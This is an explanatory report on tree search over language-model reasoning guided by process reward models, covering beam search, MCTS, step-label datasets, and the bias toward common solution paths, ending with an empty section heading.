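# Exploration and exploitation in language-model tree search guided by a process reward model

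## Step-by-step search and the choice it must make

A large language model writes its answer to a problem piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an error in the second line of a calculation can spoil everything that follows. One remedy is tree search, a technique much older than language models. The model tries several continuations at each stage, the unfinished attempts are scored, and the search continues from those that look promising. In the form this report examines, a second learned model, called a process reward model, does the scoring. Because that model makes mistakes, following its scores closely can discard correct work, while following them loosely wastes computing time on bad work. Researchers call this tension the exploration–exploitation dilemma.

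### How a solution becomes a tree

In a tree search on a school mathematics problem, the problem statement is the root of the tree. Each edge is a reasoning step, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Each node is a prefix, which is the problem plus the steps written so far, and each leaf is a finished solution with a final answer. A language model called the generator proposes the next steps. It samples its words from a probability distribution, so two requests from the same prefix can produce different steps, and the tree branches there.

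Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) formalize this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Moves are deterministic, since adding a given step to a given prefix always yields the same longer prefix. A leaf earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and its reasoning valid, and 0 otherwise. Listing every possible step at a node is impossible, so the search is limited to the branches the generator produces.

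A prefix is viable if it can still lead to a correct solution. Its value is the probability that a given generator, continuing from it, will reach the correct answer. If one continuation in fifty succeeds, the prefix is viable but its value is only 0.02. With an answer key, one could estimate the value by having the generator complete the solution many times and calculating the fraction of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the correct answer. This method can't be used on a new problem, because there is no answer key.

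*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a process reward model, or PRM, as a model that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the newest step, and returns a score for that step. An outcome reward model scores only a complete response. Developers train PRMs on solutions with labelled steps, but they differ on what the score means. Cinquin and colleagues read it as the probability that a prefix is viable. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained their PRM to estimate the prefix's value.

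### Best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N, which involves no branching. The generator writes N complete solutions independently, the PRM scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because a PRM scores each step separately, the system needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score per solution. Snell and colleagues used the score of the last step, while other systems use the minimum or the product. The generator finishes every solution it starts, so the scores affect only the final choice.

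Beam search uses the scores much earlier. In the version that Snell and colleagues tested, with a budget of 16 and a branching factor of 4, it runs as follows:

1. The generator samples 16 first steps.
2. The PRM scores each of them.
3. The search keeps the 4 with the highest scores and drops the other 12.
4. From each survivor the generator samples 4 next steps, which makes 16 prefixes again, and the procedure returns to the scoring.

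It stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds. A search that keeps only one prefix at each step is called greedy.

Pruning permanently discards a prefix and all its possible continuations. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that safe pruning requires a sound test, meaning one that rejects a prefix only if it has no correct completion. Learned scorers generally do not guarantee this. Pruning still helps when the scores are good enough, because it frees the budget for better prefixes. On competition mathematics, Snell and colleagues found that beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, this advantage shrank, and beam search often did worse than best-of-N.

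Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree and returns to it many times. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, describe one round in four operations. *Selection* walks down from the root, choosing at each node the child with the best sum of average score and a bonus for rare visits. *Expansion* has the generator add several new steps at the node where the walk ends. *Simulation* completes each new prefix by rollouts and averages the scores of the finished solutions. *Backpropagation* carries these averages and the visit counts back up the path, where they affect the next selection. A branch with a poor first score stays in the tree, and the search may come back to it. Jiang and colleagues also expanded every node in the first layers before the search proper began, so as to catch more of the correct early steps. (Their scorer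 was an outcome model, which is why it needed finished solutions to judge.)

### The dilemma, with two slot machines and with prefixes

The standard illustration of the dilemma is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player does not know. Suppose the left lever pays a coin on 60% of pulls and the right lever on 40%. A greedy player tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, the left lever pays nothing on its trial and the right lever pays. The left lever's average is then zero and the right lever's can never fall to zero, so the player pulls the worse lever forever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives this set-up as the classic case for deliberate exploration. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the simplest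 remedy is to pull a lever at random occasionally.

Greedy search sometimes does little harm. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when a machine has very many levers and many of them are nearly the best, a greedy player soon settles on a good one while a player who explores more is still trying them out. Reasoning should be similar. If many routes lead to the right answer, losing one matters little, so greedy search should be risky mainly on problems where only one or two routes work.

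In a tree of solutions, the search must choose between extending the prefix that scores best and extending one that scores worse but may be misjudged. The analogy with the bandit is imperfect because the gambler receives real payouts, whereas the search has only the PRM's estimates. Scoring the same prefix twice usually gives the same number, so the search gets new information only by extending the prefix and scoring the later steps, and even those scores come from the same PRM.

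Snell and colleagues argued that exploration has little place in PRM-guided search. In their view, the random elements of MCTS serve mainly to learn a value function, and a system with a trained and frozen PRM already has one, so it should exploit. This argument depends on the quality of the scores. Cinquin and colleagues note that greedy search would be optimal if the PRM ranked all possible steps correctly and the search could list them. In their measurements, however, the scores tracked correctness fairly well near the end of a solution but less well early on, when pruning does the most damage.

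### A common route that fails and a rare one that works

An example adapted from Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, shows how a search loses a correct answer. The question is whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. One route compares the numbers from left to right without adding them first. This works for simple questions, such as whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but here it compares 0.8 with 2.11 and gives the wrong answer. The other route adds each side first and correctly finds that 3.9 is greater than 3.11.

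Few current models would get this sum wrong, and the probabilities and scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. We also assume that the generator makes no further mistakes once it has chosen a route.

| First step | Generator's probability | PRM score | Value on this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: compare from left to right | 95% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rare: work out both sums | 5% | 0.4 | 1 |

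The score of 0.8 is understandable because the common step works on most problems that look like this one, and a scorer that cannot distinguish the exception from the rest will rate it highly.

A greedy search samples four first steps and keeps the one with the highest PRM score. With probability 0.95⁴, about 81%, all four are the common step, and the search never finds the correct route. In nearly all the remaining cases, the sample contains both kinds of step, and the search drops the rare one because it scores 0.4 and the common one scores 0.8. The correct route survives only if all four samples are the rare step, which happens about six times in a million. A single solution written without search would be right 5% of the time, so on this problem PRM guidance is far worse than no guidance.

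The search can thus lose the correct route at two points. The generator may never propose the unusual step, and then no rule for choosing among prefixes can help. If the generator does propose it but the search prunes it, more sampling does not help, because taking 16 samples instead of four raises the chance that the rare step appears at least once from 19% to 56%, but the greedy search still discards it. A wider beam may not save the step either. If the search keeps four prefixes out of 16, about 15 of the 16 will on average begin with the common step, and copies of that step will take all four places.

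*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in its mathematical analysis of beam search, between a correct step that is sampled too rarely to pass a minimum threshold and one that passes but is then ranked too low to be kept. The search it analyses ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities rather than by a PRM, but with either method, accurate scoring later on cannot recover a correct prefix that has been dropped. The size of the scoring error hardly matters, since a correct prefix scored 0.40 loses to a wrong one scored 0.41 just as it would with a wider gap. This is why Hariri and colleagues hold that the order of competing prefixes within one problem often matters more than how well calibrated the scores are.

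### Coverage and the answer returned

Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions is correct. Accuracy is the share for which the single answer the system returns is correct. Accuracy cannot exceed coverage, because a selection rule can only pick a correct solution if at least one of the N is correct.

In the example, 64 independent solutions include at least one that takes the rare route with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. If the PRM still scores finished solutions of the common kind higher, best-of-64 returns the wrong answer whenever the pool contains a common solution, which is practically certain.

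To estimate coverage, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled a large number, n, of solutions per problem and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that a random selection of k of them contains no correct solution is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the problems gives the coverage estimate, pass@k. With a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a benchmark of competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the accuracy of answers chosen by voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The coverage figures count correct final answers, so they may include some solutions reached by faulty reasoning.

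The gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy is smaller when N is small. Cinquin and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Coverage was 79.8%, and best-of-8 accuracy was 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, neither significantly different from best-of-8, although both generated considerably more text.

Coverage needs some care in a tree search because the solutions left at the end of a beam search share ancestors. Sixteen solutions may all descend from the same first step, and however high their scores, they can easily contain fewer distinct ideas than 16 independent attempts.

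### Where such search stands in 2026

Models trained to reason at length on a single path are now a strong alternative to search over prefixes. Hariri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning, and Qwen3, which lets users set a budget for "thinking". Such a model needs no separate mechanism for comparing prefixes, but it has no other branch to fall back on, so it must detect and correct any early error on the same path. The two approaches can be combined, and neither makes the other redundant in principle.

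*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the computation required and the quality of the reward as the main obstacles for tree search. In the survey, tree search does best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. MCTS systems in those areas routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next word. On open-ended writing, the gains over strong baselines are usually marginal, and where the scorer's ratings are only weakly related to correctness, more search can lower accuracy. Developers also train the next generator or reward model on the good solutions that search finds, so search can be useful even if it isn't run for every question.

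## What a process reward model learns from its labels

How a process reward model scores an unusual step depends on the solutions in its training data and how their steps were labelled. Language models write most of those solutions, so approaches they rarely use are also rare in the data. When such an approach appears, some labelling methods are more likely to label its steps as incorrect.

### Correct steps and promising steps

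A PRM may learn to predict either whether a step is correct or how likely a prefix is to lead to success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "PRM" only for the first kind of model and calls the second a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers use "PRM" for both.

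Suppose the problem is to count the ways to make 50 cents in coins. One solution starts with a generating function, a product of polynomials that has the counts as its coefficients, and another starts by listing cases. Both first steps are correct. But this generator often makes mistakes when it multiplies long polynomials, so it correctly finishes only 10% of the solutions that start with the generating function, compared with 60% of those that start with a list (both numbers are invented). A PRM trained on correctness should score both steps close to 1, while one trained on value should score them 0.1 and 0.6. A greedy search using the value scores will drop the generating function, which is reasonable if the same generator has to finish the solution. However, the 0.1 depends on the generator as much as on the step, and a model that is better at algebra might succeed 90% of the time.

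An incorrect step can also still lead to a correct answer. If a step contains an arithmetic slip that the generator fixes half the time, the prefix has a value of 0.5.

Human labelling rules often mix whether a step is correct with whether the correct solution can still be reached after it. *AutoPRM* (2024) instructs annotators to find the first step that is either wrong or makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises it.

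### Human labels: PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, collected at OpenAI. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A single generator, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote almost all the solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. This should help unusual routes, since a person can recognise a sound step even if few of its continuations succeed.

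For about 95% of the labels, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was more informative than labelling obvious failures. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the labellers, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. In the resulting dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are.

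This procedure corrects the PRM when it scores a wrong solution too high. It rarely corrects the PRM for scoring a correct solution too low, because such a solution has the right answer and a poor rank, and either is normally enough to exclude it from labeling. Yet scoring correct solutions too low is what makes a search miss an unusual correct path. Lightman and colleagues note that their PRM still regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. Some of those problems may have been hard by any method, though, so this is only indirect evidence about unusual methods.

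PRM800K's labellers usually stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this cut-off to reduce the cost of labelling and to make the comparison with final-answer labels fair, since the step labels on a wrong solution then add only the position of the first mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a more conceptual reason for stopping there, arguing that later steps inherit the error and so their own correctness is ill-defined. Because of the cut-off, the dataset has almost no labelled examples of a solution that goes wrong and then recovers.

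### Rollout labels and the unlucky correct step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts written from each step by a model called the completer. A step's *soft* label is the share of its rollouts that are correct. Its *hard* label is 1 if any rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. Two models each wrote 15 solutions to every problem in the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, ran eight rollouts from each step, and trained their PRM on the hard labels of the resulting set of about 440,000 solutions.

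A hard label can mark a correct step as wrong because every rollout from it happens to fail. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time after the generating function, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For the list of cases, where it succeeds 60% of the time, the probability is 0.4⁸, or less than 0.1%. A viable prefix with a value of 0.02 gets a hard label of 0 about 85% of the time. Soft labels avoid this all-or-nothing cutoff, but they average 0.1 for the generating function and 0.6 for the list, so a PRM trained on them still learns to score the list higher.

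One wrong label can also remove the rest of a solution from the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who built a similar dataset, deleted every step after one labelled incorrect. If the rollouts cause the opening step of an unusual solution to be labelled incorrect, the PRM never trains on the later steps that show where that step leads.

Running more rollouts makes hard labels less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to accept wrong ones. With 29 rollouts, a correct step that the completer finishes 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of failing, but a wrong step that it repairs equally often has a 95% chance of passing. The hard label can't distinguish the two because it depends only on how often the completer succeeds. On 160 grade-school steps that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more, which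 they attributed to wrong steps that passed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with only a few successful rollouts often succeed for incidental reasons, such as a later self-correction. Discarding those steps would make the labels less noisy, but would also remove difficult correct steps.

The figure of 86% looks optimistic for harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried seven completers on a test subset of PRM800K, and the hard labels agreed with the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. PRM800K is a difficult test because many of its solutions were chosen for their convincing mistakes. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four completers and 3,400 human-annotated solutions, and found that labels that flagged a mistake too early were concentrated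 on questions the completer rarely solved. Wang and colleagues had also found that a completer gave worse labels on questions missing from its own training data.

A rare step can still be easy to finish. In the earlier question about 0.8 + 3.1, the rare route always succeeds once chosen, so every rollout would confirm it, but the route may never appear in the dataset. If the generator takes it 5% of the time, eight sampled solutions have only a 34% chance of including it, although similar problems in the training set may supply other examples.

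Rollout labels also affect how a system should combine the step scores. Suppose the generating-function solution reaches the correct answer and its three steps have values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If the system uses the minimum, the finished solution scores 0.1 because its opening was difficult. If it uses the last score, the solution scores 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, whereas the minimum and the product suited PRMs trained on human or model judgements. Wang and colleagues had used the minimum.

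### Labels from final answers

Training an outcome-supervised value model requires no rollouts. Developers check the answers of finished solutions and label every step in a solution 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single label is weak evidence about any one step, but the model learns from the average over many solutions. If a tenth of the solutions that open with a generating function reach the right answer, the prediction with the lowest training loss for that opening is 0.1.

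Such a model can learn from any finished solution with a checkable answer, so its data can cover far more problems than human labellers could. Each route appears in the data about as often as the generator takes it, unless the developers rebalance the data. A route that the generator never takes is absent, and one that it takes rarely and usually gets wrong contributes only a few labels, mostly zeros.

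Outcome labels can produce a better guide for search than step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran beam search, keeping four prefixes and sampling eight continuations of each. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 75.2% with an outcome-supervised value model and 59.8% with a PRM trained on human step labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the type of label, because the two models were trained on different solutions and the PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. Still, it makes sense that a search would benefit from scores that reflect which prefixes its generator can finish correctly.

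### Labels from another model

A language model can also read a solution and judge each step (LLM-as-a-judge). The verdict does not depend on whether anyone can finish the solution, so the generating function has a fair chance of passing. However, the judge may mistake a method it does not recognise for an error. Agreement on labels also varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers question answering with document retrieval, reports 84% agreement between the labelling model and the researchers on 50 solutions. When newer models audited the labels, agreement beyond chance, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.82 on final answers but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning.

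Gadetsky and colleagues also removed the explicit verdict. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step, measured the probability a language model assigned to each placement of the first minus, and trained a PRM to predict the most probable placement. This method needs neither human labels nor known answers. But they applied it to the solutions in PRM800K, so it changed the labels but not the range of solutions.

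Formal proof checkers are stricter, and they can reject a sound step because of how it is written. In one case from *LeanPRM* (2026), a step used a true fact about divisibility, but its translation into the proof language Lean cited a library lemma in a form that the installed version did not accept, so the step was labeled incorrect in the data.

### What the "Lessons" study found

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods by training PRMs on each kind of label and testing them on ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 annotated solutions that Ding and colleagues also used. For each solution, a model must find the first error or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without.

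| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Error-free olympiad solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 93.8% | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the least training data. The column on olympiad solutions matters more for unusual paths. The PRM trained on the new rollout data rejected most of the error-free olympiad solutions, though it accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems. When a judge model labelled the same training solutions instead, the resulting PRM accepted nearly all of the error-free olympiad solutions, as one would expect if rollouts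 often cause correct steps on hard problems to be labelled wrong. But the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite fault. It accepted almost everything and located only 7.4% of the olympiad errors. Rollout labels can evidently be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the completer and the problems.

In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on the new rollout data scored highest of the four, but all four did worse than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-N counts correct answers even when the reasoning is flawed, so it can overrate a PRM that fails to penalize bad steps.

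Zhang and colleagues' fix, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge model place the first error at the same step. It kept about 40% of 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on those roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. On a set of 3 million samples, filtering kept half, and hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering. They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct, but results got worse as they raised that number. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

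However, filtering cannot give the unusual step a correct label. If all eight rollouts fail after the generating function step but the judge marks the step correct, the labels disagree and the filter removes the solution, along with its false label. If the judge also marks the step wrong, the labels agree and the false label stays in the dataset.

Later methods for correcting labels have similar limits. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find rollouts that reached the right answer by openly correcting the step being labeled, and counted those rollouts as failures. With one completer, label accuracy rose from 61% to as much as 71%. This method catches wrong steps labeled correct but not correct steps labeled wrong, because a later failure is no evidence about the step before it. To address those, they replaced a label with the PRM's own score whenever the two differed widely, then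 retrained the PRM. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both. However, the second correction helps an unusual step only if the PRM already scores it well.

Ding and colleagues ran rollouts only on questions that the completer solves fairly often, which gives cleaner labels but drops the hard questions. For steps shortly before an apparent error, they also divided each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question. If the completer solves a question 10% of the time, a step from which it also succeeds 10% of the time gets the full label of 1. If an easy, common route raises the overall rate to 60%, the same step gets 0.17, because the correction adjusts for the difficulty of the question but not of the route.

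### Too much credit for plausible wrong steps

Labels can also lead a PRM to accept too many incorrect steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, call this overcredit bias. On PRMBench, another test of step-level judgement, the filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to imbalanced data such as PRM800K, where nearly three in four steps are correct, and to a training loss that treats each step in isolation. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the main training data for Zhang and colleagues' PRM came from rollouts and a judge model. Not all PRMs show this bias. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B recognised 73.9% of incorrect steps but only 52.3% of correct ones.

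Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same prefix. The share of incorrect steps that passed fell to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that failed rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off and report higher accuracy in best-of-N and beam search. They also prove a limit on best-of-N with a pass-or-fail scorer. If a share *p* of solutions is correct and the scorer passes a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α), however large N is. With *p* = 0.2, the ceiling is one third at α = 0.5 and one half at α = 0.25. Failing some correct solutions imposes no such ceiling, because a large enough sample will include another correct one that passes.

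That reasoning is less reassuring for tree search, because it holds only if the PRM accepts at least some correct solutions to the problem. If only one route works and the PRM always rejects it, sampling it again won't help, and beam search will have pruned it early anyway.

Two details of PRISM may also bias the PRM against unusual paths. To create more pairs, PRISM takes later steps from the same solution and labels them as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix. This teaches the PRM to reject premature conclusions, but it could also teach it to penalise legitimate shortcuts. PRISM also discards pairs in which the current PRM scores the incorrect step above the correct one, because such pairs are too hard to learn from reliably. In the earlier example, where the common wrong step scored 0.8 and the rare right one scored 0.4, this rule would discard the pair that could correct the mistake.

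### Learning that errors can be repaired

Some PRMs treat the first error as final. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models the chance that each step enters a "wrong state" from which the solution can no longer reach the answer, so the score can only fall. Models that reason at length often go back and fix a mistake, so a search guided by such a score may prune a prefix in which the model has already corrected its error.

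In reasoning state propagation, a method from Gan and colleagues, the score can rise again. For each new step, the PRM estimates the probability *b* that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability *r* that it repairs an invalid one. If *v* is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the new probability is *v*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *v*)*r*. With *v* = 0.3, *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.8, the score rises from 0.3 to about 0.85. If repair were impossible, it would be about 0.29.

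Because each score depends on the one before, a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps. This let Gan and colleagues combine a fifth of PRM800K with many more solutions that had only outcome labels. In the beam search described above, their PRM reached 78.6% accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, against 75.2% for the value model. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across two benchmarks. The extra data widen the range of solutions in the PRM's training data, but the range is still limited because a judge model had already filtered them for confident cases. Public step-labelled data contained very few examples of actual recovery, so Gan and colleagues had another language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check the repair estimates. The estimates were generally higher for real repairs than for errors that persisted.

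## The case that the reward model favours common solution paths

The generator's habits shape a PRM's training data. It is a further claim that these habits also shape the scores, and that a search guided by the scores therefore discards correct but unusual work. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The labelled solutions mostly follow routes that the generator often takes.
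2. A PRM fitted to those labels gives common routes higher scores, on average, than rare ones.
3. The search keeps the prefixes with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. So when only a rare route solves a problem, the search drops the correct prefix, and sampling more candidates makes this more likely.

The first premise holds for the main public datasets, and the third describes greedy search and beam search. The remark about sampling follows from the other premises. If the generator proposes the common step with probability *p*, the probability that none of *N* samples contains it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so when *N* is large, the common step is nearly certain to appear and outscore an uncommon one.

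The second premise is the weak point. A PRM trained on few examples of a route must extrapolate from other steps, and it could score the route too high as easily as too low. The argument therefore needs a reason why the PRM would tend to score rare routes too low. One reason is that a correct step can be labelled wrong if the solution is hard to finish from there and the rollouts fail. A more general reason is that common routes may be common because they usually work, in which case their average label really is higher. Bu and colleagues built a formal theory on this second reason in a 2026 workshop paper.

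### A proof in a simplified model

Bu and colleagues replace the language model with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state stands for a logical assertion. The states lie in *L* layers, with questions in the first and answers in the last, and each reasoning step moves one layer down. From any state, up to *M* next states are likely, each with probability roughly 1/*M*. Any other possible next state has probability well below 1/*M*². A path that uses only likely moves is "easy-to-reason", and a path with at least one unlikely move is "hard-to-reason". Bu and colleagues assume that the generator has learned the chain's probabilities exactly, so "hard" means that the generator rarely produces the path, regardless of its mathematical difficulty.

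A question state represents a class of similar problems, such as comparisons between two numbers. A path is *valid* if it is one of the methods that solve problems of that class, and *correct* for a particular problem if it solves that problem. The central assumption is that the chance that a valid path is correct on a randomly drawn problem equals its share of the total probability of all valid paths. For example, an easy path with 95% of that probability is correct on 95% of the problems, and a single hard path with the remaining 5% is correct on 5%.

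In this theory, the PRM's score for a prefix is the prefix's value averaged over the problems in the class. Under Proposition 4.2, the PRM scores the easy step higher than the hard one wherever a valid easy path and a valid hard path separate.

Theorem 4.1 concerns a problem on which every correct path is hard and branches off from a valid easy path at an unlikely move. For any small number ε, the search fails with probability at least 1 − ε once it samples enough candidates. The result applies to choosing the best of *N* next steps, beam search of any width, and best-of-*N* over complete solutions with an outcome model. The required *N* is of the order of log ε / log(1 − 1/*M*) for the two step-by-step methods and log ε / log(1 − 1/*M*^(*L*−1)) for complete solutions. With *M* = 10, *L* = 4 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 29 candidates per step or about 3,000 complete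 solutions. Step-by-step selection fails with far fewer candidates because one common step is much easier to sample than an entire common path.

The theorem shows that even a PRM that estimated average correctness perfectly, without noise or false labels, would cause this failure. However, the preference for common routes is built into the theorem's assumptions. For complete solutions, Proposition 4.2 follows directly from the assumption that more likely paths are more often correct. The single-step version adds only a limit on the number of valid hard paths. The theorem gives no evidence that the first assumption holds for real solutions.

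### The proposed remedy and the simulation

As a remedy, Bu and colleagues propose sampling a path at random instead of taking the one with the highest score. The probability of choosing a path *o* is proportional to

*p*(*o*) × exp(λ*R*(*o*)),

where *p*(*o*) is the generator's own probability, *R*(*o*) is the path's score and λ sets how much the score counts. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. At λ = 0 it reproduces the generator's habits, and as λ grows it approaches the choice of the highest score. Soft best-of-*N* approximates it by sampling among *N* complete solutions, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. A step-by-step version gives each prefix the score (1/λ) log E[exp(λ*R*)], where E averages over the continuations, and in theory it produces the same distribution over complete paths.

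Bu and colleagues tested these methods on a small chain with four layers of two states each. The target task has one easy path, with an expected correctness of 0.73, and three hard paths, with values of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. A second task starts from the other question state. The table gives the percentage of easy, hard and invalid paths that each method produced, with *N* = 15 and λ = 0.5.

| Method | Target task: easy / hard / invalid | Second task: easy / hard / invalid |
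|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 21.67 / 8.07 / 70.27 | 20.03 / 1.10 / 78.87 |
| Best-of-*N*, outcome reward | 21.00 / 7.30 / 71.70 | 20.23 / 0.97 / 78.80 |
| Best next step, PRM | 99.13 / 0.87 / 0.00 | 13.42 / 36.77 / 49.82 |
| Soft best-of-*N* | 8.98 / 19.30 / 71.72 | 7.00 / 17.27 / 75.73 |
| Step-by-step Gibbs sampling | 17.23 / 36.10 / 46.67 | 12.02 / 38.02 / 49.97 |

Several rows do not fit the theory, but the results on the target task seem at first to support it. PRM-guided selection almost eliminates the hard paths, and soft best-of-*N* more than doubles their share, although nearly 72% of its output is invalid.

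Bu and colleagues write that outcome-reward selection also over-favours easy paths, but its results barely differ from the generator's. If each draw had a 21.67% chance of giving the easy path, 97% of runs with 15 draws would include it at least once, and a method that picks the highest score should then return it if the reward favours that path.

The soft best-of-*N* row conflicts with the formula. Because the easy path has the highest score, the exponential factor can only raise its share relative to the hard paths. Applying the formula to the generator's row gives about 28% easy, 8% hard and 64% invalid, so the hard paths gain nothing. Treating all 16 paths in the chain as equally likely and then applying the exponential factor gives 8.7% easy, 18.9% hard and 72.4% invalid, which is close to the reported figures. The step-by-step row fits the same calculation over the eight paths that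 start from the right question. The simulation seems to have left out the generator's probabilities, so the extra hard paths probably come from near-uniform sampling and are not evidence for the remedy.

On the second task, PRM selection raises the share of hard paths from 1.10% to 36.77%, the opposite of its effect on the target task. Choosing at random among the eight paths from that question would give 12.5% easy, 37.5% hard and 50% invalid, very close to the reported row. This is probably because the scores were computed for the target task and don't distinguish between the second task's paths.

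So only the PRM's result on the target task clearly matches the theory, and that result follows almost automatically from giving the easy path the highest score.

The simulation is more useful for showing how much harm such a preference does. Given the listed probabilities and correctness rates, a single unguided attempt from the right question would succeed about 32% of the time, while always taking the easy path would succeed 73% of the time. On about 20% of problems no path is correct, because the model treats the correctness of each path as independent. Theorem 4.1 concerns only the remaining 7% or so, where a hard path is correct and the easy one is not. Bu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.71 for the generator alone, 0.65 for PRM selection and 0.73 for step-by-step Gibbs sampling. In this simulation, PRM guidance makes a single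 attempt much more likely to succeed but slightly lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

The theoretical guarantee for Gibbs sampling is also modest. With a suitable λ, Gibbs sampling keeps the chance of solving a problem that needs a hard path above a chosen minimum, but that minimum must be lower than one divided by the number of paths from the question. With 1,000 paths, the guaranteed chance is below 0.1% per attempt. Gibbs sampling can stop selection from eliminating a rare path, but it still needs many attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

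The step-by-step Gibbs score and the ordinary PRM score can rank different next steps highest, although Bu and colleagues state that the best next step is always the same under both. Suppose that every continuation of one step has a correctness of 0.5, while 45% of the continuations of another have a correctness of 1 and the rest 0. The ordinary score is higher for the first step, at 0.5 against 0.45. But the Gibbs score is higher for the second at λ = 0.5, because the average of exp(λ*R*) is about 1.292 for the second step and 1.284 for the first. The Gibbs score gives some extra credit to a prefix with a few excellent continuations, which could occasionally help a rare route even in a greedy search.

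### Rare methods that work more often than common ones

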